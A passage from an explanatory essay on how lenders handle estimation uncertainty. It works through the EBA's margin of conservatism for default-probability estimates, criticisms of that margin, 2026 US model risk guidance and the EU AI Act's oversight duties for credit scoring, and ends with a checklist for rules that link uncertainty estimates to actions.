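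The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains how to set the margin in guidelines that have applied since January 2021. Under the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), the bank first corrects any known bias, which can move the estimate up or down. The result is its best estimate. It then adds three amounts:

- category A, for flaws in data or methods, such as missing default dates;
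- category B, for changes in lending standards, the market or the mix of borrowers;
- category C, for general estimation error, which must be above zero.

Suppose a group of 1,000 borrowers had 20 defaults in a year, a rate of 2.0%. The bank finds that it missed some defaults and corrects the estimate to 2.1%. It adds 0.1 percentage points because the correction is itself uncertain (category A) and 0.2 because it has since relaxed its lending standards (category B). For category C, the guidelines require an amount that reflects the statistical spread of the estimate, but they don't prescribe a formula. If defaults are independent, the standard error is about 0.45 points. A bank that wants 90% confidence that the true rate is no higher would multiply this by 1.28 and add about 0.6. The final estimate is

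2.1% + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.0%.

With only 100 borrowers and the same default rate, category C would be about 1.8 points. The calculation understates the uncertainty for real loans, because defaults cluster in recessions.

Under this rule, if a bank finds that its current borrowers differ from those in its data, and that this biases the estimate or makes it more uncertain, it has to correct the estimate and add a margin rather than just record an amber alert. It also has to document each flaw, report the three categories separately and plan how to repair the causes. Categories A and B can fall to zero once the bank has repaired the causes.

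The margin is mostly fixed because the bank sets it for a whole segment of borrowers. One provision comes closer to reflecting uncertainty about individual borrowers. When a model relies on a borrower's financial statements or credit bureau records that are more than 24 months old, the model or the rating process must include a conservative adjustment. Two otherwise identical borrowers can therefore get different estimates because the bank knows less about one of them.

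The effect on an individual loan is small. For example, suppose a bank would lose half the debt if an unsecured consumer loan defaulted. Raising the default estimate from 2.1% to 3.0% increases the capital required by the standard formula from about 5.2% to 5.6% of the loan. It also increases the expected loss by 0.45% of the loan, which the bank has to cover with provisions or more capital. If these additional funds cost the bank 10% a year, the higher estimate adds about 8 a year to the cost of a loan of 10,000. This is enough to influence prices across a portfolio but will rarely determine whether one applicant gets a loan.

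### Hidden in a number, or open to audit

Critics can argue that a mandatory margin hides the uncertainty it is meant to address. Someone who sees only the final 3.0% can't tell whether the bank is sure of 3.0% or has a best estimate of 2.1% and little data. An underwriter might then add more caution. The margin also leads to wrong decisions if a lender uses it when the goal is expected profit. Adding five percentage points to the 12% risk of Anna, the earlier applicant, would make the lender refuse a loan that is profitable on average.

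The size of the margin can be arbitrary too. Suppose none of 100 borrowers has defaulted. The highest default rate consistent with this record is 2.3% at 90% confidence and 4.5% at 99%, so choosing the higher confidence level nearly doubles the estimate. The EBA's discussion paper *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* (2026) acknowledges that banks calculate category C in very different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, and that the methods can be too conservative for portfolios with few defaults. The EBA is considering a more standard method for category C and an optional, simpler fallback for the other two categories.

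A fixed add-on is useful because an outsider can check it. A supervisor can recalculate 2.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6, read the reason for each part and compare the total with later default rates. Checking a separate uncertainty estimate for each borrower is much harder. The EBA makes a similar point about models that give every borrower an individual default probability. Each probability may occur only once, so the bank has to group borrowers before it can test the probabilities. Fewer than 10% of the default models that banks use to calculate capital requirements work this way, and most assign borrowers to grades instead.

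Simpler capital rules generally have to be more conservative, and they can also encourage banks to take on riskier assets that need no more capital than safe ones. The EBA observes that, at the extreme, regulators could require a euro of shareholders' money for every euro lent and abolish all the other capital rules. This would need no risk estimates, but it would make lending very expensive.

The criticism that the margin hides uncertainty is only partly right. The guidelines require banks to record the best estimate and the parts of the margin separately, but people who receive only the total don't see them. A bank could show its underwriters the 2.1% and keep the 3.0% for capital. The criticism that the margin's size is arbitrary is harder to answer, but an EBA staff paper, *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, proposes one solution. It adjusts the capital formula for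 estimation error so that defaults exceed the predicted limit exactly as often as intended. A supervisor could then judge a margin by whether it achieves the stated level of protection.

### Rules that rely on monitoring and oversight

US regulators give banks much more freedom. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the possible financial harm from using models, including decisions based on their output. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the change for national banks. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the withdrawn documents, which include 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

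The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks keep checking whether a model performs as expected. If it doesn't, this "may warrant" an overlay (a manual adjustment to the model's output), a change to the model or a new model, depending on the bank's policy. The guidance also recommends named people for each task, procedures for responding to problems and a clear allocation of resources, all of which the Swedish companies lacked.

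The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including those two kinds.

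The EU's AI Act is binding but contains little about individual decisions. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud (Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 (law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026) postponed the duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which contain nearly all the duties relevant to a lender.

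From that date, the supplier of a credit-scoring system will have to manage its risks, declare how accurate it is and design it so that people can oversee it and override its output. The lender will have to assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. Before first using the system, lenders will also have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights and state in that assessment what they will do if the risks materialise.

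That last duty comes closest to a pre-agreed action, but the lender chooses the action. None of these duties sets a level of uncertainty at which the lender must refer an applicant to a person. A lender could comply by letting an underwriter override the model, even if nothing ever prompts the underwriter to do so.

### What a written rule must contain

A rule that links an uncertainty estimate to an action has to settle in advance what people would otherwise argue about after an alert:

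- which estimate the rule uses, and what happens if it is missing or out of date;
- the threshold, and the costs from which the organisation calculated it;
- the action, and how soon it must happen;
- one person with the authority and budget to carry it out;
- how many cases staff can review, and which ones they drop if there are too many;
- who may make an exception, and where they record the reason;
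- how often to compare the results with those of a tuned fixed margin.

For the shop with unit costs of 18 and 2, the rule could be to order up to the model's 90% quantile for each product every Monday. Each month, the planning manager would check the last 100 orders. Demand should have exceeded the quantile in about ten of them. If it exceeded the quantile in 17 or more, the manager would switch to the tuned fixed margin the same day and keep it until someone had corrected the model. If the quantiles are right and the orders are independent, about 2% of checks would trigger a switch. The manager's bonus would have to depend on the total cost of shortages and leftovers, because a target for leftover stock alone would discourage the manager from following the rule.
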